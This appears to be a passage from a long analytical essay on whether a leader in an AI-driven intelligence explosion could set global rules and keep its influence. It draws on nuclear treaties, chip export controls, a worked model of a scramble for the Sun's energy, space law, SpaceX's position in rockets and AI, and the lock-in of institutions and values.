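Followers can also control inputs the leader needs. Forethought expects Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, because chip factories and the machines inside them take a long time to build. These countries could demand a say in the rules in exchange for supplying chips and equipment.

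Conditions on access are already common. For example, when an AI company trains its model to refuse to help make a pathogen, the refusal applies in every country where people use the model, even though no foreign legislature approved it. The rule is effective only until someone offers an equally capable model without it, which would take roughly three to eight months based on the lags testers measured in 2026.

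Influence over standards does not depend only on having the best technology. Scott observes that the European Union hopes its AI rules will set a global benchmark, as its privacy law did, although no European company leads in AI. Foreign firms followed the privacy law because they wanted European customers. Scott also thinks that open Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 help China shape technical standards, so an actor that is behind can gain influence by giving its product away.

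The inventor of a technology decides how it is designed and who may have it. The American armed forces built the satellite navigation system GPS, and until 2000 they deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than their own. Civilian users everywhere were subject to this rule without having agreed to it. The European Union and China later built their own systems, partly to avoid depending on an American one.

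### The decisions at stake

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists "grand challenges", decisions that an intelligence explosion would force on the world. A development counts as a grand challenge if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. The list includes new weapons, surveillance, automated armies, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

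A leader would have good reason to want a worldwide ban on engineered pathogens, since a release anywhere could kill people everywhere. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europeans, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think an engineered disease could spread faster and kill nearly everyone it infected. Better technology would also make gene synthesis cheaper and reduce the skill it requires. A leader could restrict sales of synthesis machines if its own companies or its allies' made most of them. It could also develop defences first, such as networks that detect new pathogens, and share them with countries that admit inspectors. But a government with its own laboratories and biologists could refuse to take part. The existing treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has limited means of enforcement, as *The Path of Most Resistance* notes. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then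 secretly expanded its weapons programme.

The leader may, however, oppose limits on drone swarms, because it would probably have the best ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that 10 billion drones the size of a large beetle, more than one for every person alive, would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Such a force would be easy to hide, and attacking with drones currently costs much less than defending against them. A leader without dominance might prefer no rule to one that also applied to its own swarms.

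Outsiders have less leverage over surveillance, because a government mostly watches people on its own territory. A leader in AI could refuse to sell a government systems that search video for dissidents or detect lies, or could sell them only on conditions. The leader would need dominance to stop a government that had its own systems. It also might not want to stop that government, since the same tools could find a terrorist making a virus.

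Digital minds are AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether such systems should have wages, property, a vote or protection from torture. Giving each running copy a vote would give most political power to whichever AI copied itself fastest. Nobody knows which systems are conscious, if any, and companies have commercial reasons to influence what people believe about this. A company selling AI companions gains if they seem to have feelings, while one selling AI labour gains if its AI denies having feelings or prefers to serve. So the developer of the most widely used AI could shape what much of the world believes about digital minds, even without power over any foreign government.

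Legal rights for AI workers would be harder to spread this way. If one country made its companies pay these workers, others could avoid the expense and grow faster. A leader far ahead could bear that cost, but one only a few months ahead might not risk losing its lead.

### Why it matters that the decisions come together

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, but that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the AI and human totals are similar in size, total research effort will grow at close to the AI's rate.

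One thought experiment replays the years since 1925 at ten times the speed to show what such rapid change might be like. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear within eight months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

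If technology advanced ten times faster, people and institutions would not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments would still sit on fixed schedules, and treaties would still take years to negotiate. During two years of drafting a treaty, 20 years' worth of new weapons would appear.

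While others negotiate rules for a new technology, the leader's practice becomes the default. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an early leader could use its temporary influence to shape national and international regulation, or file patents on an unprecedented scale. This advantage grows when many decisions come up in a short period. If ten major rules come up over 50 years and a new actor takes the lead every five years, each leader has the largest say over about one rule. If all ten come up within five years, a single leader may have the largest say over all of them.

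This argument holds only if the lead doesn't also start changing hands faster. In the example, if a new leader emerged every six months, each leader would again set about one rule. Kokotajlo's correction to his own argument suggests that leads do get shorter as progress speeds up, at least while followers can learn from the leader. The case for a single rule-maker is therefore much stronger if only one developer's research accelerates than if everyone's does.

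Followers have more influence before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. Both could therefore gain from a binding promise to share and to respect each other's sovereignty. After the race, the winner would no longer have this reason to agree. Rules made early could also shape what comes later, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the current talks on autonomous weapons as an example.

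### What earlier leaders got

The Baruch Plan was the first attempt by the leader in a powerful new technology to write the rules for it. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. Inspectors would look for violations, and no member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed getting rid of the bombs before setting up the controls. A UN commission endorsed the American approach that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted the plan.

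The United States won a favourable vote but no treaty, and it gave up nothing because its offer had depended on a deal. Its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world did not enable it to set the rules for that weapon. But it had only nine bombs in 1946, which gave it a lead rather than dominance, so the failure is evidence about the weak version only.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 achieved far more. The United States wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but in 2026 nine did. Nearly every other country has promised not to acquire them, although the treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep theirs.

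The United States made considerable concessions to get the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had to write the treaty with its main rival, the Soviet Union, and it dropped a plan for a nuclear fleet with crews from several NATO countries, which the Soviets opposed. The nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States also offered to open its civilian plants to inspection, and the treaty's first term was only 25 years. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea signed but later left and tested a bomb. After India's first test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear equipment began to coordinate limits on their sales, supplementing the treaty with controls on inputs.

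When the United States set up Intelsat, the organisation behind the first global network of communications satellites, it was the clear leader in the technology and began with about 61 percent of the votes. The first agreements were temporary, which Forethought says helped persuade other countries to join. The permanent terms came into force nine years later and limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes.

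The United States imposed its 2022 chip controls without first reaching an agreement with other countries. It wanted to keep China from getting the most advanced chips and the machines for making them. Under its "foreign direct product rule", it claims authority over goods made abroad if American technology or equipment was used to make them. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so TSMC needs an American licence to make certain chips for Chinese customers, even though the factory, its owner and the buyer are all outside the United States.

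The controls made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China. The Netherlands and Japan added restrictions in 2023, after the United States spent months persuading them. But smugglers brought banned chips into China through other countries, and Chinese developers stayed within months of the leading developers. Scott adds that, because of the American decision, companies have to certify that they comply with several overlapping sets of export rules.

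American chip companies lost sales, and China learned to use the same method. In October 2025 it announced that foreign goods containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earth metals would need a Chinese licence. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended its rule for a year and the United States suspended a new rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. In December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip in return for a quarter of the revenue. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, the United States still had to decide in September 2026 whether and how to restrict China's access to advanced chips (CNAS 2026).

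### How using influence can reduce it

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. Even the leader could lose influence, because using its advantage gives others a reason to escape it.

When the United States denies China chips, for example, it exercises influence, but it also gives Chinese companies a reason to design substitutes and other customers a reason to worry about depending on American suppliers. An AGI leader short of dominance couldn't fully avoid a similar tradeoff with its own systems. If it sold access widely, other countries would come to rely on its AI and might accept its conditions, but they could also learn from the AI and catch up. If it kept the AI to itself, its lead would last longer, but foreign hospitals and ministries would have no access to lose by ignoring its wishes.

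### Shared rule-making in November 2026

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover such weapons.

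The American lead in AI had little to do with the failure to agree on an autonomous weapons treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them could have blocked a treaty, and the rule benefited Russia as much as the United States. The American lead is more visible in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, but it is not binding.

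The other governments could go ahead alone. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, pointed out in August that 65 parties, a bare majority, could call a negotiating conference under another article of the same convention. The 98 that are open to negotiations are well above that threshold, but some might not vote to start them against American wishes. In 1997 a large group of countries agreed outside the UN's consensus forum to ban anti-personnel landmines, and the United States, Russia and China never joined.

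Twelve days before the Geneva decision, France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of advanced AI alone. The United States and China did not sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral did, and they promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the document has no means of enforcement. Still, France obtained promises from two of the leading AI developers without their government's signature. For rules that depend on how companies train and run their models, those promises may matter more than the signatures of several countries with no large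 AI industry.

### Evasion, and whether AI could make enforcement cheap

Rules set by a single actor are hard to enforce because other people evade or resist them. Smugglers got around the chip controls, and Soviet scientists kept making biological weapons after their government signed a treaty banning them. Greater military power doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Perry World House argues that several constraints on turning military capability into political results would remain after AGI, and that some might get worse. The United States had far better technology than the Taliban for 20 years, but the Taliban still returned to power in 2021.

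A supporter of the strong version can reply that AI would make enforcement much easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several technologies that might help. AI could search vast amounts of surveillance data for signs of a forbidden weapon. Two countries could restrict their automated armies to actions a treaty allows, or have a third party's "treaty bots" enforce it. Privacy-preserving monitoring might let an AI inspector confirm that a laboratory was making no pathogens and then delete everything else it had recorded, which would remove a common reason for keeping inspectors out.

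These tools would be most useful for rules that most governments already want but don't trust one another to keep. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a ban on biological weapons, which they think all major countries would probably prefer if they could verify compliance. A leader could gain a lot of influence by supplying the inspectors, though other countries would first need to be sure that the inspectors weren't also spying on them.

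When a government rejects a rule outright, enforcing the rule may be harder than detecting the violation. In 1992, international inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006, because nobody was willing to fight the war that stopping it might have required. Easier inspection would not have changed that. A leader able to disarm North Korea with few losses could have enforced the rule, but it would already have had the dominance that the strong version requires.

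AI could also make evasion easier. If a few people with a good model can do work that once took a weapons institute with thousands of staff, inspectors will have fewer salaries and buildings to trace, and fewer people will be in a position to defect. Inspectors looking for an army of beetle-sized drones might have to find one hangar among all the world's warehouses.

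## The winner's influence over space settlement

The Sun gives off about 380 trillion trillion watts, and less than a billionth of that reaches Earth. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. An actor that collected one ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would have more than 200,000 times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Whoever controlled solar energy beyond Earth would therefore control nearly all the resources available to anyone, regardless of how countries had divided the land, oil and factories on Earth.

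People have hardly begun to use the energy available in space, partly because it costs so much to keep workers alive there. AI could run robots that mine planets or asteroids and build more robots, and the leader in AI would probably have such robots first. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, argues that a country or company could use them within the solar system to turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent material superiority without fighting anyone. It also argues that almost all the resources anyone will ever use are outside the solar system, so how people divide them could matter for a very long time.

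### Two claims about taking resources in space

In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson claims that a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by taking a share of space in proportion to the size of its economy. Suppose a country has 20 percent of the world's people, land and sunlight but produces 90 percent of world output because it has far better technology. Eventually its technology reaches the limits of what is possible, other countries copy it, and the leader's share of output falls back towards 20 percent. But if the leader takes 90 percent of the solar system's energy while it is ahead, it keeps about 90 percent after the others catch up, because they can't collect sunlight that the leader is already collecting.

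The second claim is that a scramble for space could turn a moderate lead into a nearly total one. A country with 60 percent of world output might end up with more than 90 percent of the solar system. This would happen only if the scramble had a winner-take-all dynamic, in which being somewhat larger or earlier brought a much larger share. Davidson finds such a dynamic plausible but leaves the question open.

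The first claim doesn't depend on such a dynamic, but under it the leader gains no relative power. A country with 60 percent of the world economy would take 60 percent of space and still have to deal with the owners of the other 40 percent. The strong version of the winner-take-all claim would follow only if the country had already become dominant on Earth. Under the second claim, a country could enter space as the largest of several powers and end up able to overrule the rest.

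### What a head start is worth

A simple calculation shows when a scramble would be winner-take-all. Two actors each have machines that build copies of themselves from materials in space. Both start with the same number of machines, which double every T months, but one actor starts L months earlier. Once both have started, the first actor's industry is always

2^(L/T)

times as large as the second's. With a six-month head start and a doubling time of a year, the ratio is about 1.41. When the two have used up everything there is to take, the first has 1.41/2.41 of it, or about 59 percent. If the machines double every month, the ratio is 64 and the first actor gets about 98 percent.

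| Head start | Doubling every 5 years | Every year | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 51% | 54% | 67% | 89% |
| 6 months | 52% | 59% | 80% | 98% |
| 12 months | 53% | 67% | 94% | 99.98% |

These figures are an illustration and not a forecast. They assume that:

- both actors start with the same amount of equipment
- the doubling time is the same for both and stays constant until nothing is left
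- every part of the resource is equally easy to reach
- each actor keeps whatever it reaches first, and nobody steals, buys, shares or destroys any of it
- nothing stops the second actor from starting

The lag between AI developers in 2026 was typically three to eight months. If that became an equal delay in space, and machines there doubled every year, as Davidson estimated for machines just after AGI, the leader would get 54 to 61 percent. The second claim therefore requires machines that copy themselves much faster, or a much longer lead. The ratio would also increase if growth were superexponential, as in Davidson's argument about economies on Earth.

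A late starter could make up for lost time by spending more at the beginning. If the first actor spent $10 billion on its first machines, a rival six months behind would need to spend $14 billion to catch up if doubling took a year, or $640 billion if it took a month.

### Dismantling Mercury

The best-known plan for such an industry has nothing to do with a race between countries. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, wanted to know how puzzling it is that nobody has seen any aliens. They argue that a civilisation able to spread between stars could also spread between galaxies, so aliens from millions of galaxies have had time to reach Earth. To show this, they work out how humans could do it. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does and to automate any task that anyone can perform. The plan has six steps:

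1. Machines set up one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, then use the power to dig up the planet and throw the material into space.
2. Factories turn half of that material into light mirrors and other solar collectors. Each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit around the Sun.
3. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury. A third of the sunlight they catch becomes useful energy, and a tenth of that energy goes into lifting more material. More collectors therefore mean faster digging.
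4. After 31 years and 85 days, nothing is left of Mercury. Most of its mass leaves in the last four years. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate satellites that together catch most of the Sun's light.
5. The swarm powers electromagnetic guns, which fire probes straight at every galaxy they can reach. Each probe carries a replicator, a 30-gram machine with an AI and small arms that can build copies of itself.
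6. A probe that arrives slows down, lands on a planet or asteroid, and starts building a swarm there. It then sends probes to the other stars in that galaxy.

The energy needed to launch the probes depends on how they slow down at their destination, because they have to carry the fuel to do so.

| Braking method | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Probes launched | Launch time with the whole swarm |
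|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

The fusion probes need the most energy, about 1.4 × 10^30 joules, which is the Sun's output for one hour. The launch takes six hours because the swarm captures only a third of the Sun's output and the guns lose half of that. Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to very distant galaxies.

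Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. A probe at 99 percent of light speed would not survive hitting a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram, so their plan sends 40 to each galaxy at that speed. If large dust particles were ten times as common, probes would have trouble getting beyond the small group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Larger replicators would also slow the launch, which would take about 750 to 11,400 years with 500-ton replicators, depending on the braking method.

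Dismantling Mercury matters more for an AI race than reaching other galaxies does, and it depends less on exact figures. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that as long as collectors can power the construction of more collectors, the swarm will be finished after a few cycles. Nobody has built a machine that can do this, even on Earth. Their timetable also leaves out the decades it might take to invent one, though an intelligence explosion could shorten that time.

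### Small differences over 55 doublings

Growing from one square kilometre of panels to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings. The plan takes about 36 years, including five for processing the last material, so the collectors double roughly every eight months on average. At that rate, a six-month head start would give the leader 63 percent of the Sun's energy and a one-year head start 74 percent, leaving the rival with a quarter or more.

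A small difference in how fast the machines copy themselves could matter more than who starts first. If the leader's machines double every year, a follower that starts six months late can catch up by the end with a doubling time about 1 percent shorter. If the leader's machines double every month, the follower's doubling time has to be about 11 percent shorter.

The same arithmetic could also favour the leader. If both sides started on the same day but the leader's better AI designed machines with a doubling time 10 percent shorter, the leader would complete 55 doublings while the follower completed 49.5. The leader's industry would then be 45 times as large, or about 98 percent of the combined total. A shorter doubling time seems more likely than a head start to produce a winner-take-all scramble, because a leader in AI would probably be better at designing machines for as long as it stayed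 ahead.

Whether the leader stayed ahead would depend on how quickly its technology spread to followers. With a doubling time of a year, 55 doublings take 55 years, which gives followers a long time to steal or copy a better design. With a doubling time of a month, they take about four and a half years. Followers would also have to replace or upgrade the machines they had already built, though a software upgrade might reach all of them within hours.

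### Whether anyone would start late

People who study space governance have argued online about when the contest would be decided. One of them divides it into three stages, in which an actor could gain control of Earth, then the Sun's energy, then the galaxy. He thinks the first stage is the most likely to be decisive but gives the second about a 30 percent chance of settling the long-term future. He thinks the third hardly matters, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop everyone else from launching probes to other stars.

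A critic replied that no capable faction would start a year late. Machines that could copy themselves in space could probably also do so on Earth, so anyone who had them would already be racing to expand. When an economy can double many times in a year, waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow for a century.

The reply works well against scenarios where one country builds a swarm while equally advanced rivals fail to notice the opportunity. It works less well if the rivals can't build the machines yet. A country whose AI is a year behind might start a year late, however much it wanted to start sooner. The AI race on Earth would then have largely decided the race for space.

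An actor that was weaker on Earth might still go to space first because it cared more about doing so. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 with a much smaller economy than that of the United States. A country losing the contest on Earth could put most of its machines into space while the leader was still building factories at home. The weaker country would give up a great deal in the short run, and the leader might quickly catch up by using its larger industry to expand into space.

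Others doubt that space would add much, since industry on Earth could grow enormously before it ran out of energy. The sunlight reaching Earth carries thousands of times as much energy as people use. If the leader's industry started out the same size as its rivals' and doubled ten times before theirs grew, it would be about a thousand times as large, and the leader might be able to dominate them without launching anything into space. In that case, expanding into space would only make the leader's dominance harder to reverse.

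### Whether the leader could keep others out

In the calculation, each actor keeps whatever it reaches first. In reality, the leader would have to defend its collectors and mines or prevent rivals from reaching them. The simplest way to keep rivals out would be to stop them from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether an actor could do this by filling the orbits around Earth with debris.

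A rocket leaving Earth orbit now has about a one in two million chance of a collision that would end its mission. The risk is low because the rocket crosses the crowded region in about eight minutes, whereas a satellite stays there for years. Even if collisions between satellites set off a chain reaction and made the region 500,000 times as dangerous, about 78 percent of rockets would get through. Because some launches would fail, each successful one would cost about 28 percent more on average.

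Someone who spread debris on purpose could do more damage. If M is the mass of the debris in kilograms, broken into fragments about a millimetre across, the expected number of collisions per launch is about

M × 1.7 × 10^−7

With 6,000 tons of debris, each rocket would have one collision on average and a 37 percent chance of avoiding any. With 20,000 tons, the chance would be about 3 percent. But the formula assumes that every fragment that hits a rocket destroys it. Forethought expects shielding to make a blockade very difficult even with large amounts of debris. Small fragments also soon fall back to Earth, so the blockading country would have to keep replacing them. Debris spreads around the whole planet, and the country would probably lose its own satellites too. The plan makes more sense for a country that already has a self-sufficient industry beyond Earth.

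Weapons in orbit could be more selective. Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (2026) summarises a conversation in which Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss whether the United States could stop rivals from following it into space. They consider the orbital interceptors planned for Golden Dome, the US missile defence project. A rocket carrying mining robots looks much like a missile in the first minutes of flight, so an interceptor that could destroy a missile might also destroy the rocket. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on American launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

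Defending collectors around the Sun could be harder than blockading Earth. The collectors would be thin mirrors spread over a vast area, and a latecomer could shade them by building closer to the Sun. The leader could then build closer still, until the heat became too much for the machines. So arriving first would not secure the sunlight unless the leader could also keep others out of closer orbits.

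Rivals would probably have some time to object. An industry that uses a thousandth of the resource it will eventually take has ten doublings left, which would take ten years if it doubles every year, or ten months if it doubles every month. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to build a Dyson swarm from Mercury, most of the planet would still be intact after 27 years. Other governments might not recognise a small mining project as the start of a swarm, but it would become difficult to explain as ordinary business if it kept doubling.

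As long as the leader's people lived on Earth, rivals could also threaten them, for example with nuclear weapons, without having to reach the leader's machines on Mercury. Davidson notes that other countries might resist a leader that took everything if they expected it to become strong enough to dominate them. He suggests that the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty. Sharing some of the energy might reassure them more. One percent of the Sun's output is about 20 million times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and giving it away would barely reduce the leader's share.

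### Whether latecomers could reach other stars

An actor that lost the contest for the Sun's energy might still settle other star systems, because launching a few probes would take so little of it. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-ton fission probes would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in a year and a half. An actor left with a hundred-thousandth of the swarm's power could launch one every second. So to keep others from settling space, the leader would have to stop almost all of their launches as well as take most of the sunlight.

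Armstrong and Sandberg describe how groups could escape a dominant power by sending a few fast probes to very distant galaxies. The probes might never be caught, because the expansion of the universe would carry their destinations out of reach before anyone could follow. To prevent this, the dominant power would need to get there first with "police probes" covering most of the universe. It might send them even if it had no other use for those galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg add that similar reasoning could lead civilisations that would rather leave the universe alone to claim it, in case others did so first. Rival countries could reason the same way about the solar system.

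A head start also matters less as distance increases. Over 1,000 light years, a probe travelling at 50.5 percent of light speed arrives almost 20 years before one travelling at 50 percent. A follower could therefore launch years later with slightly better engines and reach most of the galaxy first. The advantage of better engines shrinks near light speed, since nobody can go much faster. If everyone's probes travelled at 99.9 percent of light speed, a probe launched a year after the first would reach each star about a year after it.

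The value of that year would depend on whether a settler could build good defences in the time. A defender can repair damage with local energy and materials, whereas an attacker 100 light years away must act on information 100 years old. If this makes star systems easy to hold, the first to arrive at each one keeps it, but otherwise being first would bring little lasting advantage. Nobody has evidence about interstellar war, so a prediction that one actor will take the whole galaxy is much less secure than a prediction that one will take most of the Sun's energy.

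### What space law allows

The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined. Article II forbids countries to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". So the United States can't lawfully annex Mars. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether a company can own the metal it digs out of an asteroid.

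A 2015 American law gives citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. Critics reply that a company that removes all of an asteroid has appropriated it by use. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that fish stocks can recover but asteroids can't. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would treat the Moon's resources as the common heritage of humanity, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

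In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies. The accords state that extracting resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation, and they provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations, in which others should avoid harmful interference. More than 50 countries have signed, but Russia and China have not. The accords are not binding, but a country that built the first base near ice at the Moon's south pole could use a safety zone to keep others at a distance without claiming the land. The United States has used its lead in space to write the first standard, as the weak version would predict.

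The treaty is less clear about sunlight. Satellites have used solar panels since 1958, and nobody calls this appropriation, but a swarm that occupied most of the useful orbits around the Sun would be harder to defend as ordinary use. Countries have already disputed scarce positions in space. In 1976 eight equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them, where a satellite stays over the same spot on the ground, but other countries rejected the claim. Under international rules, positions and radio frequencies go mostly to whoever applies first, with some set aside for countries that have not yet launched satellites. A similar rule for orbits around the Sun would favour the leader in AI.

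Forethought describes the American stance on private extraction as very permissive and says it is unclear which private uses would breach the treaty. It suggests agreeing on limits before anyone can take much, perhaps with rules that apply only once an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. A new law could also require international agreement before anyone claims resources outside the solar system. Governments think rapid expansion into space is very unlikely in the next few decades, so few would object to such a law today, but they also have little interest in negotiating about it.

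Even a clear rule might not restrain a dominant winner. The treaty created no court or police, and any member can leave with a year's notice. If the number of machines doubled every month, an industry could grow about 4,000-fold during that year. A leader that still feared its rivals would have more reason to comply, especially if breaking the rule would unite suspicious countries against it.

### SpaceX's position in rockets and AI

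SpaceX, the company with the largest lead in space in 2026, also develops AI. It has owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, since February 2026. Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026) cites the company's prospectus for the claim that SpaceX has launched more than 80 percent of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023. In 2025 SpaceX launched over 2,200 tons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that SpaceX carries out five of every six American launches.

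The US lead in launch capacity could grow further. Forethought estimates that SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its largest rocket, is in regular use. If two sides sent up self-copying machines on the same day in proportion to their launch capacity, a side with 99 percent would start with 99 times as many machines as the other. That is a head start of more than six and a half doublings, or more than six years if the machines double in number every year. If countries took space in proportion to their launch capacity instead of their economic output, the United States would get nearly all of it, although it produces only about a quarter of world output.

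A lead in launches would matter most at the beginning. A square kilometre of collectors as heavy as those in Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would weigh about 3,900 tons, less than SpaceX would launch in two years at its 2025 rate. Mining and factory equipment would add to this, and reaching Mercury takes far more fuel than reaching Earth orbit. But once the first machines were making others from local materials, growth would no longer depend on rockets from Earth. Rivals would therefore need to build launch capacity before the scramble began, or make a smaller and lighter set of machines that could start the same process.

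SpaceX is not nearly as dominant in AI as in space launch. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the leading models in October 2026, would need someone to launch their machines, and SpaceX might need better AI than its own to design them. Each side could therefore demand a share of the other's gains. Such a bargain would probably keep the gains in the United States, but it would make a single winning company less likely.

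SpaceX is trying to combine more of the industries needed for space settlement. After the company listed its shares in June, Musk announced plans for 100,000 satellites and for data centres in space, according to Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026). SpaceX has also been discussing a merger with Tesla, Musk's electric car company, which makes batteries and is developing humanoid robots. The talks had advanced by December 1 (SatNews, *SpaceX and Tesla Advance All-Stock Merger Talks Amid AI and Chip Push*, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Musk's share of the votes at 84 percent in SpaceX and 20 percent in Tesla, and estimates that he could have about 74 percent in the combined company. With that share, he could direct a company with rockets, AI and robots even if every other shareholder objected.

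The American government could still object. *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (Gold, 2026) cites a former Justice Department official who thinks the risks to the merger are real. SpaceX also needs American licences to launch, and the Outer Space Treaty makes the United States responsible for supervising what its companies do in space. But the government relies on SpaceX to launch many of its own satellites, and it might also hesitate to slow the company down if it saw SpaceX as its best chance of getting to space resources before China.

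## How long the winner's influence could last

The claim's sixth premise is that the winner's influence lasts. Even a winner that set the rules for biology, weapons and space would matter little to the distant future if everyone undid its decisions after it fell. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) list values, institutions and the distribution of power as separate things that can lock in. Values are what people or AI systems care about, institutions are arrangements such as laws, courts and treaties, and power is the ability to get one's way.

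The institutions a winner creates can outlast its power. The US Constitution took effect in 1789 and is still in force, though the last of its signers, James Madison, died in 1836. It has also outlived a bargain the framers struck to protect slavery, which an amendment abolished in 1865. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should have, points out that values can also outlive institutions. The Habsburg Empire broke up in 1918. Almost 90 years later, economists compared people on either side of its old border, within the same modern countries, and found more trust in courts and police on the Habsburg side.

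A winner could lose its power within a few years and still shape the next thousand years through a treaty or the goals it gave its AI. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Will MacAskill focuses on values because he thinks the survival of a particular ruler or regime matters much less.

### How AI could make an institution last

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was very uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards, which doesn't require everything to stay the same.

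An institution with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. To bring the risk that low, a winner would need lasting records of its values, AI that faithfully acts on them, protection from revolts and disasters, and no outsider more powerful than itself.

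Rulers in the past left their wishes in wills, scriptures and the memories of followers, who could forget or reinterpret them. A winner with AGI could train an AI that understands its constitution in detail and save the result as a file. Computers keep files intact by comparing copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each of three copies independently had a 1 percent chance of an error in the same place in a year, the chance that at least two had it would be about 0.03 percent, and far smaller with more copies. Storing the AI requires little progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. But an exact copy preserves mistakes too, so the winner has to get the AI's goals right before saving it.

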